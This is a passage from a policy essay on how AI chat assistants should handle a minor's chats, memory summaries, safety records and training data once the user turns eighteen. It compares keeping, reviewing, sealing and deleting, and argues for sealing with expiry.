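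|---|---|---|
| Original chat | Yes | Yes, apart from a delay for backups |
| Saved memory | Yes | Yes, if it also deletes the chat that could recreate it |
| Memory summary | Probably | Only by rebuilding it from the remaining chats |
| Safety record | Often, with exceptions | Yes, once no exception applies |
| Model trained on the chats | Disputed | No, except by retraining |

The summary is a harder case than the first two because software writes it, possibly years after the chat. A line that ChatGPT wrote when Hannah was 19 isn't obviously data "collected" from a minor, even if it is based on something she wrote at 14. The better reading is that the line must be erased along with the original message, since otherwise a company could preserve any disclosure by paraphrasing it. In the Nowak case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam answers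 were the candidate's personal data, so an assistant's opinion of Hannah should count as her personal data too.

The company should delete the old chats and have the system write a new summary from whatever remains, because a conclusion deleted from one sentence of the summary may still affect others. Even then, the system could reconstruct her illness from an adult chat, such as one where ChatGPT wrote "given your history with food" in an answer when she was 18. To find such passages, a company would have to record which old memories the system used for each answer. It could then remove the passages that repeat those memories, or at least show her those passages.

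A safety record, such as a note that Hannah was in danger, is among the most sensitive things a company holds, but the company may need to keep it to answer a lawsuit or comply with a law. The Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists legal obligations among the exceptions to erasure, and the CNPD lists legal claims. These exceptions cover only the processing necessary for those purposes. If a company keeps the record for its lawyers, it has no reason to let the assistant read it when Hannah asks for a recipe, for example. The company should store the record separately and delete it when the reason for keeping it ends.

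Her chats are hardest to erase from a trained model because it doesn't store them as separate files. Training on them slightly changed numbers in the model that millions of other texts also affected. Researchers have methods for making a model "unlearn" particular data, but the only dependable way to know that nothing remains is to retrain it without that data, and one person's request will hardly ever justify the cost.

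Regulators nonetheless now treat models as within their reach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. The Board said this depends on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order the company to erase the training data or even the model, much as the FTC did with the Kurbo weight-loss program in the United States.

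Such an order punishes the company for unlawful training, but it doesn't give an adult a practical way to remove her childhood chats from a model that was trained lawfully. Keeping minors' chats out of training would protect her better. Markey's bill would require this, with an exception for safety work, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) finds that only a smaller subset of state data provisions would restrict training on minors' data.

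### Four policies for the eighteenth birthday

Erasure rights help only people who remember what they disclosed and ask for it to be deleted. What a company does by default when a user turns eighteen would affect everyone else. The company could keep everything, ask the user to review her memories, seal the childhood material until she opens it, or delete it.

New York's consent rule is the existing law closest to sealing. California's July bill extended deletion by default to all of childhood. Nobody has tested the four policies against each other, so the versions compared here come from analysis, and the table's entries are judgments.

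| | Keep everything | Ask her to review | Seal until opened | Delete by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The disclosure at 14 | Can still shape answers about food | Depends on her reply | Stored, but out of answers | Gone, except from trained models and legal records |
| Useful history | Kept | Mostly kept | Out of use until she opens it | Lost unless she saves a copy |
| Safety if she is still ill | The assistant knows | The assistant knows unless she deletes it | Needs an exception for recent warnings | The assistant doesn't know |
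| Parents' access | A parent who knows her password can read it | The same, and the notice may tip a parent off | A separate login can keep a parent out | Nothing left to read |
| If she ignores the notice | Old notes stay in use | Needs one of the other policies as a fallback | She can still change her mind | She can't undo it |

The last row matters most. By the rough estimate given earlier, about 14 million ChatGPT users turn 18 each year. If one in ten responded to a notice (an invented figure, but not a pessimistic one), the default would apply to the other 12.6 million. Asking users to review their memories is therefore a good addition to another policy but can't replace one.

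If the assistant keeps everything when a user turns 18, a student whose birthday falls mid-semester faces no disruption. But she has to find old notes she may have forgotten, and this option leaves the most data exposed to a breach or a bankruptcy sale.

Of the four policies, deletion best protects her from data breaches and sales, and it keeps her parents from reading her old chats. It is also the only one that can destroy something she later needs. A chat in which she described abuse at 15, or in which the assistant gave her dangerous advice, may be evidence. Many American states give people harmed as minors extra time to sue after they turn 18. Automatic deletion on her 18th birthday could destroy that evidence just as she becomes able to use it, which the company might welcome.

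Sealing looks like the best default, provided it does more than hide the chats from the sidebar. The company shouldn't sell sealed material or use it to tailor answers, write summaries or train models. Hannah could open a single chat, a subject or the whole archive. The main objection is that a sealed archive can still leak, so it should expire. If the company deleted the archive after two years and reminded Hannah a month before, her disclosure would be deleted when she turned 20 unless she chose to keep it.

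Sealing by date also makes mistakes less harmful, because software doesn't have to recognize every sensitive chat. If the company seals all the old chats and carries over a short list of ordinary facts, a mistake usually means the assistant forgets something minor, such as her preference for worked examples. The list could include instructions she wrote herself and her current school subjects. Allergies are an exception because forgetting one can be dangerous, so the notice should ask her about them directly. In New York, the company could use the same notice to ask for her consent to carry the list over.

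Someone who is still ill at 18 also needs an exception. Short-lived safety notes like OpenAI's could provide it if they were extended to eating disorders. Hannah recovered at 16, so her notes would have expired by the time she turned 18. If another girl had asked, three weeks before her 18th birthday, how to hide weight loss, the assistant would still have a note of it and could take it into account if she then asked for a strict diet.

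Parents should have no say in opening the archive, even if they originally agreed to the assistant's memory. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took a similar view of erasure in *Case Studies Erasure*. A charity had asked about a parent who wanted old data about a now-adult child deleted, and the regulator advised that the right now belonged to the child and that the parent could no longer make the request directly. Because a parent may know the password to an account set up years earlier, the company should require a new login method before anyone can open the archive.

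Companies may resist sealing because it makes their product worse on the user's birthday, and they would be tempted to put a large "Restore my memories" button in the notice. Many users would press it without reading, as people do with cookie banners. The assistant could instead offer to open old material when it would help. If Hannah asked about organic chemistry, it could tell her that she has sealed chemistry chats and let her open only those, while her conversations about food stayed sealed.
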